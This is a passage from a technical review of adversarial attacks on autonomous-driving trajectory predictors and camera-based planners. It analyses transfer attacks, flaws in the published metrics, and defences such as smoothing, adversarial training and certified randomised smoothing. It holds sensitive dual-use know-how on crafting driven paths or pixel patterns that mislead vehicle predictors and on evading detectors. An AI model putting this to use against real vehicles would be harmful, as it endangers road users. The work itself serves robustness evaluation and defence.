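The surrogate may take different inputs from the target. For example, FQA takes only positions, while Trajectron++ also uses speed, acceleration and sometimes a map. A driver can't set speed and acceleration independently of the positions, because they follow from them. A path chosen to attack FQA will therefore also change the accelerations that Trajectron++ uses, but the search doesn't select those changes to increase Trajectron++'s prediction error.

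The attacker must also guess the target's sampling rate and history length. Zhang and colleagues write that most models use two to three seconds of history at 2 to 10 samples a second. An attack made on a surrogate that takes two samples a second doesn't specify how the car moves between samples, but those movements will affect the predictions of a target that takes ten.

Even an attacker who uses the right sampling rate doesn't know exactly when the target takes its samples, and this can weaken the attack. Take the simple predictor that extends the car's last movement. In the zigzag from the white-box example, the second-to-last position shifts 2.2 cm to the right and the last one 2.2 cm to the left, and the forecast drifts 31 cm to the left on average. Suppose the target samples a quarter of a second earlier and the car's shift changes evenly between the planned points. In the target's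 samples, the last position is then unshifted and the one before it is 1.1 cm to the right, so the drift falls to 7 cm. An attacker can allow for this by averaging the surrogate's error over several sampling times during the search, but this weakens the attack at any single time.

In the published tests, the attacker does not have to make most of these guesses. Zhang and colleagues ran the source and target models on the same dataset, Apolloscape, and Cao and colleagues ran both on nuScenes, so the two models in each pair share a sampling rate, a history length and a kind of traffic. An attacker on the road could be wrong about several things at once, but these tests only measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has the wrong architecture or, in some pairs, is wrong about the map.

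### Nine in ten paths transfer, but how much of the error?

Zhang and colleagues used white-box attacks to generate paths against FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, then tested each model's paths on the other two. The transferred paths increased the target model's error, compared with no attack, in 90.25% of cases. Their transfer score for each pair ranged from 15.5% for paths made on GRIP++ and tested on Trajectron++ to 64.7% for paths made on Trajectron++ and tested on FQA.

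Both results can be right because the 90.25% counts any increase in error, however small. A path that raised GRIP++'s ADE to 7.14 m and Trajectron++'s from 1.31 to 1.50 m would count as a success, although Trajectron++'s forecast would have barely changed. The count also needs a control, which should be random feasible paths that deviate as much as the attacked ones. Random changes to a path would raise the error in many scenes too, particularly where the original forecast was accurate and almost any movement makes it worse.

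The score has the flaw described earlier: it divides total errors instead of increases, so a harmless path still scores above zero. Written out for the six error measures $m$, it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{6} \frac{E_T^{(m)}(H+\Delta_S)}{E_S^{(m)}(H+\Delta_S)} .$$

The average errors that Zhang and colleagues report for Apolloscape can be used to estimate a harmless path's score. For paths made on GRIP++ and applied to Trajectron++, the ADE gives 1.31/7.14 = 18% and the FDE gives 2.28/10.74 = 21%. The signed deviations give between −4% and 3% each, and the average of all these percentages is 6.5%.

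The same data give an upper reference point, the score the target would get if the transferred paths harmed it as much as its own white-box attack does. This can exceed 100% when the target is more fragile than the source. The last column of the table shows how far the reported score is along the way from the no-effect score to this reference point. The middle two columns and the last one are calculated from the published averages.

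| Made on → applied to | Reported score | No effect | Same as white-box | Share of white-box effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ → FQA | 64.7% | 11% | 67% | 96% |
| GRIP++ → FQA | 60.8% | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Trajectron++ → GRIP++ | 39.5% | 10% | 90% | 37% |
| FQA → GRIP++ | 42.8% | 12% | 133% | 25% |
| GRIP++ → Trajectron++ | 15.5% | 7% | 117% | 8% |
| FQA → Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 8% | 155% | 6% |

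These shares are approximate. They use ratios of averages, so they would change if the published scores were instead averages of each scene's ratio. A single share can also hide differences between the six measures. Still, the differences between targets are much too large to come from rounding.

Against FQA, an attacker who has never seen the model does nearly as well as one with full access. The transferred attack scores 64.7%, and FQA's own white-box attack would score only 67% on the same scale. Both scores are well below 100% because they are divided by the errors of Trajectron++, which is more fragile in sideways deviation and so has larger errors. With averages this close, the transferred paths probably beat the white-box attack in some scenes, which would mean that the gradient search on FQA missed worse paths there. A scene-by-scene comparison of the two attacks would show whether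 this happens.

Transferred attacks lose more than nine tenths of their effect against Trajectron++. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because Trajectron++ uses more features of the trajectory, and an attack computed on fewer features can't fully reproduce the error. Their explanation fits the low scores for both source models, but three models are too few to distinguish it from other explanations. A plausible cause of FQA's weakness is that it relies mostly on the last two positions, which an attack on almost any predictor will disturb.

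The choice of attack therefore changes which predictor looks best. Under white-box attack, FQA has the smallest ADE of the three. If the ADE follows the shares in the table, transferred paths give Trajectron++ an ADE of around 1.7 m and FQA about 5 m or more. A developer would choose Trajectron++ if worried only about attackers without access to the model, and FQA if expecting the weights to leak. This comparison uses one dataset with loose limits on acceleration, and tighter limits could change the ranking again.

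### Dividing the increases

Cao and colleagues avoid the problem of clean errors in their transfer test of AdvDO, the attack that searches over acceleration and curvature, by measuring increases in error. Their transfer rate is the increase in the target model's error divided by the increase in the source model's, averaged over ADE, FDE, miss rate and off-road rate. They tested AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a map. The rate is at least 77% between models with the same backbone (underlying network).

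Each backbone appears only twice, once with a map and once without, so the 77% describes an attacker who knows the target's design and is wrong only about whether it uses a map. That mistake seems to hinder the attacker only slightly. Attacks between AgentFormer and Trajectron++ are the harder and more realistic case. Cao and colleagues conclude that the paths can transfer there too, but this would be true whether 20% or 70% of them did, so a developer can't use it to judge how much protection an unusual architecture gives.

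The definition of the rate is also ambiguous. It could compare percentage increases, each relative to the model's own clean error, or the increases themselves. The second reading fits the white-box results better. When AdvDO fixes the car's starting state, it raises the four measures by an average of 78% on AgentFormer with map and 56% on AgentFormer without map. If the rate compared percentages, a rate of 77% from the model with map to the one without would mean a rise of 60%, so the transferred paths would harm the target more than paths computed on the target itself. If the rate compares plain increases, transferred paths as harmful as the target's own would give a rate of about 91%, and 77% is unsurprising. The variant that fixes the final state leads to the same conclusion.

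Dividing by the source's increase has a drawback of its own, because the source's fragility affects the result. If a path adds 2 m to the target's error, the rate is 25% when the source's error rose by 8 m and 50% when it rose by 4 m. The danger to the target is the same. For judging one target, it is more useful to divide by the increase that a white-box attack causes on that target:

$$\frac{E_T(H+\Delta_S)-E_T(H)}{E_T(H+\Delta_T)-E_T(H)},$$

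where $\Delta_T$ is the change that the white-box attack finds on the target. This ratio gives the share of the measured white-box damage that an attacker can cause without access. The last column of the table above approximates it for the six measures together. A value near 0 can mean that the attack didn't transfer, and a value above 1 means that the white-box attack was too weak. Reporting the three errors themselves, in metres, lets readers calculate whichever ratio they need.

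### A test on newer predictors

Bai and colleagues tested their generative attack, EL-Attack, on more recent designs. They trained its generator on VectorNet, which represents the road and the traffic as connected line segments. The generator succeeded almost as often on TNT, which first predicts where a car is heading and then how it gets there, but less than half as often on Traj-LLM as on VectorNet. Bai and colleagues write that the generator's trained weights also work against other predictors, though they don't state outright that they left the generator unchanged for each target.

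The paper reports no transfer score, and its published errors allow only a partial one. Under attack, the ADE is 4.77 m on VectorNet and 3.11 m on Traj-LLM. Dividing the second by the first gives 65%, a little above the highest score in the 2022 test. But Traj-LLM's ADE is already 1.88 m without an attack, so the attack added 1.23 m, and an unattacked trajectory would score 39%. The paper gives no unattacked errors for VectorNet or TNT, so readers can't calculate the increases for those models or compare all three on equal terms.

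The FDE figures make the comparison even less reliable. TNT's FDE under attack is 7.34 m and VectorNet's is 5.01 m, so the transferred attack would score 147%. VectorNet's FDE is also only 5% above its ADE, which is odd because errors normally grow towards the end of a forecast. Several baseline errors in the same table match values published earlier for other models.

If the success rates are accurate, white-box tests can understate a model's vulnerability. On TNT, the white-box attack SA-Attack succeeded in 72% of cases, while a generator trained on another model succeeded in 88%. The likely explanations are that SA-Attack's search stopped too early or that the generator could use paths outside SA-Attack's limits. Bai and colleagues didn't hold both attacks to the same limit on deviation, so it is unclear which explanation is right. They also ran TNT inside a driving system on a test vehicle,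 with simulated attackers in four kinds of road scene. They describe errors in all four but give no success rate.

The 42% success rate on Traj-LLM is some evidence that attacks transfer less well to a very different architecture. It is weak evidence that Traj-LLM is robust, because no attack in the comparison was computed on Traj-LLM itself. A white-box attack on Traj-LLM might succeed as often as on the other two models.

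### Camera-based driving models

Some driving models take camera images and output a path for the automated vehicle itself, without a separate trajectory predictor. An attacker can alter the pixels or change how another car drives, and recent work has tested whether each kind of attack transfers to other models.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) altered pixels in camera images to attack DiffusionDrive and three versions of a model called GTRS. All four models score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. For the transfer test, they computed one pattern of small pixel changes on a source model, added it to every frame from one camera, and ran the other models on the altered frames. They measured driving with a score from 0 to 1 that combines safety, progress and comfort.

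The paper reports near-zero transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS models, but gives figures only for the GTRS family. Transfer within that family was small. A pattern made on GTRS-DP lowered that model's own score from 0.87 to 0.09, but GTRS-Dense's only from 0.862 to 0.776. A pattern made on GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score from 0.875 to 0.808.

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that transfer works slightly better from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense than in reverse, since the score fell by 0.086 in the first direction and 0.067 in the second. This ranking also depends on the denominator. Transfer from GTRS-DP looks weaker as a share of the fall on the source model (11%, against 23% from GTRS-Dense), but stronger as a share of the fall a white-box attack causes on the target (about 30%, against 9%). The collision rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 79, so the test probably covered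 79 moments of driving. The pattern from GTRS-DP added three collisions and the one from GTRS-Dense added five, so the asymmetry is small enough that it could easily be chance.

Their attack success rate has the same weakness as the 90.25% for trajectories, because it appears to count every recording in which the driving score fell at all. The rate is 100% for the transferred patterns, even in cases where the score fell by only 0.03. In a separate test with patches placed on other vehicles, Bouzidi and colleagues used randomly textured patches as a control. These left the average scores almost unchanged but counted as successful in 42% to 55% of the recordings. A success rate near 50% on such a measure therefore means no effect.

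*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes how a nearby car drives. It generates candidate manoeuvres, such as cutting in or overtaking in a blind spot, simulates them with a vehicle model, and favours those that come close to the automated vehicle without hitting it. It then renders the scene as video. The search doesn't run any driving model, so every model tested was in effect a black-box target. The table gives the share of moments in which each model's planned path leads to a collision, averaged over planning horizons of one, two and three seconds.

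| Model | Original traffic, re-rendered | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16% | 1.67% |

In a further test, Xu and colleagues kept only the scenes in which one model collided at least once, then ran the other models on those scenes. They found that a substantial portion of the scenes also made other models fail. They used the first model, the surrogate, only to select scenes and did not compute paths on it.

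Interpreting such a result requires knowing how often the other models fail on unfiltered scenes. A scene has about 39 moments and counts as a failure if there is a collision in any of them. SparseDrive's planned path leads to a collision within three seconds in 2.4% of moments. If these moments were scattered at random, about 62% of scenes would contain at least one. Real collisions cluster in the same scenes, so the true figure must be lower, but a high failure rate after filtering doesn't by itself prove that two models share a weakness.

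Both studies tested DiffusionDrive. Pixel patterns made on GTRS barely affected it, while the altered traffic raised its collision rate tenfold. The datasets and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that transfer depends more on what the attacker changes than on whether the model uses cameras.

### Why pixels and paths may differ

An altered path describes a real movement of the car. If the car drifts left over its last few positions, any model that has learned how cars move will predict some further movement to the left. Altered pixels don't correspond to anything in the traffic, and their effect depends on how a particular network processes an image, so there is no reason to expect another network to respond in the same way.

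Differences in input preparation also hinder transfer. DiffusionDrive shrinks the camera image to 256 by 1,024 pixels, while the GTRS models use 512 by 2,048, so the same pattern reaches the two kinds of network in different forms. Bouzidi and colleagues list this as one cause of the failed transfer, along with different image encoders and different ways of producing the path. The GTRS models share an encoder and preparation steps, which would explain why the attack keeps some of its effect when transferred between them. The sampling rate plays a similar role for predictors, but the published tests used the same rate for both models.

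Transfer also depends on how many inputs the attacker controls. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.29 for an attacker on Apolloscape, who chooses 12 numbers, and 0.0006 for a colour image at GTRS's resolution, which has about 3.1 million. The harmful directions of two unrelated image models can therefore have almost no overlap, while those of two predictors usually overlap more by chance. That overlap can also be negative, in which case the attack reduces the second predictor's error. Having few inputs thus makes transfer easier without guaranteeing it, and the low scores against Trajectron++ come from a setting with only 12.

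The pixel test was also harder in that it used one fixed pattern for all frames, while the tests on predictors computed a new path for every scene. This may explain some of the difference in transfer.

### Whether a robust surrogate transfers better

An attacker can choose a surrogate that is easy to fool or one that resists attack. An attack on an easily fooled model may exploit a quirk that other models lack. A robust model has fewer such quirks, so an attack on it has to use changes that affect models more generally. But if the model is robust because it ignores part of the input, the attack won't exploit that part, even if the target depends on it.

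Three simple predictors show that the answer can depend on the target. All three forecast the next 12 steps from four past positions and start from the last one. They differ in how they estimate the car's sideways movement. One uses the last movement, another averages the last two movements, and another fits a straight line through all four positions. Write $x_1$ to $x_4$ for the leftward shifts, from the oldest position to the newest. The average leftward deviations are

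$$D_{\text{last}} = 7.5\,x_4 - 6.5\,x_3, \qquad D_{\text{two}} = 4.25\,x_4 - 3.25\,x_2,$$
$$D_{\text{line}} = 2.95\,x_4 + 0.65\,x_3 - 0.65\,x_2 - 1.95\,x_1 .$$

Suppose the attacker may shift each position by up to 10 cm and the limits on the car's motion have no effect. The table gives the deviation in centimetres, with the worst case for each target in the bottom row.

| Attack made on | Last movement | Last two movements | Fitted line |
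|---|---|---|---|
| Last movement | 140 | 42.5 | 23 |
| Fitted line | 10 | 75 | 62 |
| Both together | 140 | 75 | 49 |
| The target itself | 140 | 75 | 62 |

The fitted line is the most robust of the three predictors, with a worst case of 62 cm. Attacking it produces a steady drift to the left, which is also the most harmful attack possible on the predictor that averages two movements. The drift hardly changes the prediction of the fragile predictor, which uses only the last movement, because the last two positions have shifted by the same amount. An experiment on the averaging predictor would therefore find that robust surrogates transfer better, while an experiment on the fragile one would find the opposite, and the two results wouldn't conflict.

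There is little evidence from driving models on whether attacks transfer better from a robust surrogate. GTRS-AUG's developers trained it to withstand altered images, so it can stand in for one. A pattern made on GTRS-AUG lowered GTRS-Dense's score by about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for a pattern made on GTRS-DP. This counts against the robust surrogate, but the GTRS-AUG pattern was also weaker on its own source model, where it lowered the score by 0.35, compared with 0.78 for the GTRS-DP pattern on its source. The two source models also differ in other ways, including how they generate paths. The transfer tests by Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used only predictors without defences, so they don't show whether a robust surrogate helps when the attack alters trajectories.

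Attacking several surrogates at once makes the result depend less on this choice. Bouzidi and colleagues propose it for driving models but don't test it. In the example, the row labelled "both together" shows a path made by maximising the sum of the deviations on the fragile and the robust predictor. That path reaches the worst case on two targets, including the one the attacker never used, and 79% of it on the third. An evaluator could also make a separate path on each surrogate and keep whichever harms the target most in each scene. That gives a better lower bound on the worst error, but it overstates what an attacker without access to the target could do, since choosing the best path requires running the target.

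## Retesting defended predictors

An evaluator needs a different kind of attack to find out whether a defence has removed the harmful paths or only hidden them from a gradient attack, but researchers have hardly tried this on defended predictors. Zhang and colleagues ran their swarm attack only on undefended predictors, and so did the transfer tests on Apolloscape and nuScenes. The published white-box tests are still informative because they show that several defences lower the error under one gradient attack and raise it under another.

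### Smoothing, augmentation and detection

Zhang and colleagues noticed that attacked paths change acceleration far more often than normal ones, and built their defences on this difference. Trajectory smoothing replaces each past position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

$$s_i' = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1}).$$

Smoothing protects the simple predictor that extends the car's last movement less against the more gradual path than against the old zigzag. If smoothing leaves the last position unchanged, since there is no later one to average it with, the 2.2 cm zigzag pushes the forecast 17 cm to the left instead of 31 cm. The more gradual path still pushes it 39 cm, down from 46 cm. Someone who replayed only the zigzag would conclude that smoothing had nearly halved the error, but an attacker who knows about the smoothing can still cause a larger error than the zigzag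 did before.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake. Their attacker knows the defence and includes it in every forecast during the search, and gradients can be computed through the averaging.

For augmentation, the researchers added random changes, within the usual limits on the car's motion, to half of the training trajectories and doubled the maximum number of training iterations. This reduced the error under attack by 24% on Trajectron++, which they think had overfitted. Smoothing helped FQA by weakening the attack's changes to the last two positions. Training with both reduced the error under attack by 26% on average (28% in the paper's introduction) and raised the error on normal scenes by 11%. Both percentages average six error measures, four of which are near zero without an attack, so the 11% is hard to convert to metres.

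Smoothing works less well on a predictor that was not trained on smoothed data. It cut the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a detector that flags a path when the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold, and they smoothed only the flagged paths. The normal error then rose by only 6%, while the error under attack still fell by 12%.

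The detector flags 88% of attacked paths and 27% of normal ones. If one car in a thousand is attacking, about 270 of the other 999 will trigger it, so roughly one alarm in 300 is real. That rate may be acceptable when an alarm only leads to smoothing, but it is too low to justify having a vehicle brake or hand over control.

The gain from smoothing could well carry over to black-box attacks, because Zhang and colleagues found that the swarm's paths also have a high variance of acceleration. It is less clear that the detector's gain would. Its output switches from no to yes at the threshold, so a gradient search gets no guidance on how to stay below it, and they don't describe an attack that tries. A swarm search, however, could discard every candidate that the detector flags. An attacker might not need to search for a path that gets past the defenses. In one of their examples, a car is changing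 lanes and the attack hides the lane change, doubling the rightward deviation from 0.61 to 1.22 m. Augmentation and smoothing didn't help, because the altered path was already smooth.

### Adversarial training

RobustTraj, the defence that Cao and colleagues built for predictors that sample their forecasts, attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to forecast correctly anyway. Write $Y$ for the true future, $L$ for the model's normal training loss and $c(H)$ for the encoded history. At each training step, the deterministic attack finds a harmful change $\Delta$, and training then adjusts the model's weights $w$ to reduce three terms:

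$$\min_{w}\; L(H+\Delta,\,Y) \;+\; L(H,\,Y) \;+\; \beta\,\big\lVert c(H+\Delta) - c(H) \big\rVert_2 .$$

Plain adversarial training has only the first term. The second keeps the model accurate on normal histories. The last term, with $\beta = 0.1$, penalises the model when an attack changes the encoded history a lot. Cao and colleagues added it because a generative model can learn to ignore an unreliable input. They demonstrated this with a model that completed images of handwritten digits from the top-left quarter. After training with adversarial noise on that quarter, the model drew digits unrelated to it. A trajectory predictor that ignored the history in this way would resist attacks but be useless. They also added training scenes, generated with a bicycle model so that a car could follow the trajectories.

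The table gives AgentFormer's ADE in metres for the best of five forecasts. The middle columns are for a 20-step gradient attack that limits only how far each coordinate moves. The last column is for the older attack by Zhang and colleagues, which also limits speed and acceleration, with a bound of 0.5 m.

| Training | No attack | Attack, 0.5 m | Attack, 1 m | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
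| Undefended | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 | 2.62 |
| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.17 | 4.14 | 6.62 | 2.72 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 | 2.86 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 | 2.14 |

RobustTraj cuts the error under 0.5 m attacks by 46% and raises the error on normal scenes by under 3%. On the one-layer version of AgentFormer, training on the deterministic attack alone provides most of the protection. The rest of RobustTraj lowers the error under 0.5 m attacks only from 3.88 to 3.69 m, but it lowers the error on normal scenes from 2.61 to 2.14 m.

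The last column of the table shows that under the older attack, plain adversarial training leaves AgentFormer with a larger error than no defence, and so does the combination of augmentation and smoothing. Both defences raise the error when there is no attack, and a weak attack adds too little error for their protection to make up for this. RobustTraj still helps, but it reduces the error by 18% instead of 46%. A developer who expects only physically possible attacks should probably plan with a figure closer to 18%.

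There is also reason to doubt the result at 1 m. Doubling the bound adds 3.48 m to the undefended model's error but only 0.13 m to RobustTraj's, and an error that barely grows as the limits loosen is one sign of unreliable gradients. The difference may instead arise because Cao and colleagues seem to have trained a separate model for each bound, so the two figures come from different models. Attacking one model at both bounds would settle the question. A cruder check is to shift the whole history by 1 m along both axes, which the limits allow. Any predictor that forecasts from the car's current position would then move its entire forecast by 1.4 m. The gradient attack adds only 0.91 m to RobustTraj's error, so this shift might do as much harm, and trying all four diagonals takes only four forecasts per scene.

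Cao and colleagues don't describe testing RobustTraj with transferred paths or a gradient-free search. Zhang and colleagues' attack has a white-box version and a swarm version, and the appendix doesn't specify which one produced the last column. It was probably the white-box version, which Cao, Xiao and colleagues ran in their work on AdvDO. RobustTraj's gain should carry over to a swarm attack if training removed the harmful paths. But the attacks used in training targeted forecasts made from the mean latent code, and the main test seems to use the same kind of attack. Both could have missed harmful paths that work through other codes, and a swarm attack that averages its scores over random codes might find them.

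#### Training on a weaker attack

In a small experiment in the AdvDO paper, Cao and colleagues tested how much the choice of training attack matters. They trained one AgentFormer model with map input on Zhang and colleagues' original attack and another on the AdvDO variant that fixes the car's starting state, then attacked each model with both.

| Trained on | Miss rate, no attack | ADE, earlier attack (m) | ADE, AdvDO (m) | Off-road rate, AdvDO |
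|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.2% | 2.34 | 3.39 | 10.4% |
| Earlier attack | 37.8% | 2.72 | 2.81 | 13.8% |
| AdvDO | 35.1% | 2.42 | 2.54 | 8.9% |

The model trained on the earlier, weaker attack does worse in every column than the one trained on AdvDO, even against the attack it was trained on. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic paths that the earlier attack produces. That attack also causes less error, so the model's training may have included fewer harmful paths.

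As with RobustTraj, testing with a weak attack reverses the conclusion, because both trained models have larger errors than the undefended model under the earlier attack. The choice of measure can also reverse it, since training on the earlier attack lowers the ADE under AdvDO but sends more forecasts off the road.

Cao and colleagues report that AdvDO training improves robustness by 54%, meaning that it removes 0.85 m of the 1.56 m of error added by the attack. The 46% figure for RobustTraj is instead the reduction as a share of total error under attack. By that measure, AdvDO training achieves 25%. RobustTraj removes 73% of the added error, compared with 54% for AdvDO training.

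In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao and Liu (2022) report reducing the impact of attacks by up to 73%. Trajectories lack the class labels that adversarial training can use for classifiers, so their method creates additional labels. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the trajectory and reconstructs it, to separate out features that have a meaning in driving, then uses those features as labels during adversarial training. Jiao and Liu report that the defence also works on attack patterns the model hadn't met. Testing on new patterns is the right approach, but these patterns can still come from a gradient search, so the result alone doesn't show that the gain holds against an attacker without access to the model.

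### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves the predictor's weights alone. It makes $N$ copies of the history, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each, runs the predictor $f$ on all of them and averages the forecasts:

$$g_N(H) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(H+\varepsilon_i).$$

An attack that relies on a narrow quirk of the model should fail on most of the noisy copies, so averaging their forecasts should dilute its effect. Averaging doesn't weaken an attack where the forecast changes in proportion to changes in the input. For the simple predictor that extends the last movement, the noise cancels and an attack moves the average forecast exactly as far as it would without averaging. Noise of 25 cm on each position also leaves a random error of about 55 cm in the mean sideways deviation, even after averaging 20 copies.

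In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (March 2026), Schumann and colleagues tested the method with 20 copies, adding the noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering. They attacked the models with their white-box search over the driver's controls, targeting the ADE. The table gives the ADE in metres for Trajectron++ and a newer model, ADAPT, at three bounds on the deviation. The noise is 25 cm unless the table gives another value. The scenes are left turns in a simulator and recordings from German roundabouts.

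| Predictor and scenes | Noise | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | none | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, left turns | none | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.26 | 2.95 |
| | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| | positions, 1 m | 6.58 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.72 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | none | 0.12 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 6.34 |
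| | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| | controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | none | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The gains range from almost nothing for Trajectron++ on left turns to a factor of ten on roundabouts, where the model also trained on noisy histories. Schumann and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy on normal scenes is marginal at most. On roundabouts, however, the error of Trajectron++ when it is not under attack rises to about three times its original value. The best kind of noise also differs between the two predictors, so a developer would have to choose it by experiment.

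The paper doesn't specify whether the attacker took the noise into account. With 1 m of position noise, ADAPT's error on left turns is lower under attack than without one, and it falls further as the bound grows. The search starts from the unaltered path, so if it had run on the smoothed predictor and kept its best result, the error should not have ended up 86 cm below its starting value. This is much easier to explain if the attack ran on the original predictor and the resulting paths were then given to the smoothed one. In that case, the table measures how well attacks transfer from an undefended model to a defended one.

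With noise on the controls, ADAPT's error on left turns also falls as the attack bound grows, from 1.56 m at a bound of 0.5 m to 1.43 m at 1 m. Schumann and colleagues count the weaker link between bound and error as a benefit of smoothing. But the larger bound allows every path that the smaller one does, so the attack at 1 m missed a path that causes a larger error, and the smoothed predictor's worst-case error is unknown.

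An attacker who knows about the noise would use expectation over transformation, as they would against a predictor that samples its forecasts. A particle swarm attack doesn't need that method, but each score now requires 20 forecasts, so an attack that took 1,000 queries now takes 20,000. Neither attack requires much computation by a developer's standards.

### Guarantees inside a radius

Randomised smoothing can also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. Bahari and colleagues applied it to pedestrian trajectory prediction, with guarantees. Two years later, Schumann and colleagues left such guarantees to future work and believed that nobody had yet applied the method to trajectory prediction.

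The guarantee rests on a property of Gaussian noise. The noisy copies form a cloud around the recorded history, and an attack moves the whole cloud. How much the moved cloud overlaps with the old one depends only on the size of the change relative to the noise. Suppose a share $p$ of the copies produces a safe forecast, meaning one whose error stays below a chosen threshold. After any change of size $r$, the share is still at least

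$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. More than half of the copies therefore stay safe for every change smaller than $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With 30 cm of noise and 99% of copies safe, $R$ is 70 cm. A change of 30 cm leaves at least 91% of the copies safe. At 80 cm, the formula guarantees only that at least 37% stay safe, so most of the copies may fail.

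The calculation doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change, so the guarantee covers gradient attacks, swarm searches, transferred paths and methods not yet invented, as long as the change is smaller than $R$. It gives no information about larger changes, and it doesn't apply if the attacker alters an input that received no noise, such as the map. It also holds only for the smoothed predictor, so a vehicle that runs the original one doesn't benefit.

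In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compute this radius for four predictors, including Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. They estimate $p$ from 10,000 noisy copies of each scene and use a cautious lower estimate, so each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy is safe, the radius can't exceed about 3.2 times the noise. More noise extends the guarantee but can reduce accuracy. Raising the noise from 10 cm to 1 m increases AgentFormer's normal ADE from 0.14 to 0.41 m but barely changes Trajectron++'s.

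They also ran PGD on the original predictors. At every radius up to the ceiling set by the noise, the share of scenes with a guarantee was larger than the share in which the original predictor withstood the attack. This is good evidence that the smoothing itself makes the predictors more robust, because PGD can only overstate the original predictors' robustness, while the guarantee can only understate that of the smoothed ones.

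The guarantees are limited. In the main test, a forecast counts as safe if the best of 20 paths has an ADE below 2 m, which is about seven times the normal error of these models, and the planner doesn't know which path is the best. A stricter version requires practically all sampled paths to be safe. In the one scene for which Zhang, Jin and colleagues report this version's results in metres, Trajectron++ has a radius of 73 cm at the 2 m threshold, and AgentFormer has no guarantee until the threshold rises to 3 m. The theorem also concerns the majority of noisy copies, but the method returns a path made by clustering the forecasts from all of them, so there is no proof that this path stays safe under attack.

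The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in all positions. A radius of 73 cm covers a shift of 26 cm in each of eight past positions. On nuScenes, an attacker who may move each of four positions by 1 m can make a change of 2 m. But the guarantee also covers zigzags that no car could drive, so the worst drivable path of a given size may do less harm than the guarantee allows for.

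Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, limit how far the forecast can move instead. One of their methods takes the median of the forecasts over all noisy copies, separately for each coordinate. By the same argument about overlapping clouds, a change no larger than $\sigma$ can't move the median beyond the 16th or 84th percentile of the original forecasts. For a predictor that returns a single path, this needs no knowledge of the true future, so a vehicle could compute it on the road. With the true future, it gives an upper limit on the error:

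$$E_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; E^{*}(\mathcal{C}_R) \;\le\; E_{\text{certified}},$$

where $\mathcal{C}_R$ contains all changes no larger than $R$, and all three errors refer to the smoothed predictor. Attacks raise the left side and better certificates lower the right side, so the gap between them shows how much about the worst case is still unknown. Bahari and colleagues also pass each noisy copy through a filter that removes noise, which makes the limits tighter.

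Both groups work with pedestrians, who move slowly and can turn on the spot. The radius the same methods would give for cars at road speed is unknown. The amount of computation is also an unresolved problem, because a vehicle that forecasts several times a second can't run its predictor 10,000 times for each forecast.

### Which defences have faced a black-box attack

| Defence | Attacks on the defended predictor | Black-box test |
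|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, smoothing and detection | White-box with the defence included, and RobustTraj's 20-step attack | None |
| RobustTraj | 20-step white-box attack, and Zhang and colleagues' attack in an unstated version | None reported |
| Training on AdvDO | Two white-box attacks | None |
| Jiao and Liu | Several types, access not given in the abstract | Unclear |
| Randomised smoothing without a guarantee | White-box attack, perhaps computed on the original predictor | None intended, possibly a transfer test |
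| Certified prediction | No attack needed inside the radius | Covered inside the radius only |

The missing tests take little computation. A developer who has trained a defended predictor normally still has the undefended one, along with the paths that caused it to make large errors. Running those paths through the defended predictor takes one forecast per scene. If any cause more error than the white-box attack on the defended predictor found under the same limits, that attack failed to find the worst case in those scenes. Paths made on a second predictor with the same defence are a harder test, because the search that produced them already had to overcome that defence. A swarm attack on the defended predictor should come next, starting with the detector and RobustTraj, where a gradient search is most likely to have missed more damaging paths.

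## Testing the predictor inside a whole driving system

Most of the tests so far feed altered positions directly to the predictor and measure the error in its forecast. In a vehicle, a perception system must first detect and track the attacker's car, and a planner then uses the forecast to choose the vehicle's own path. Both stages can weaken an attack, but perception also gives an attacker another way to reach the predictor.

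### What perception and planning change

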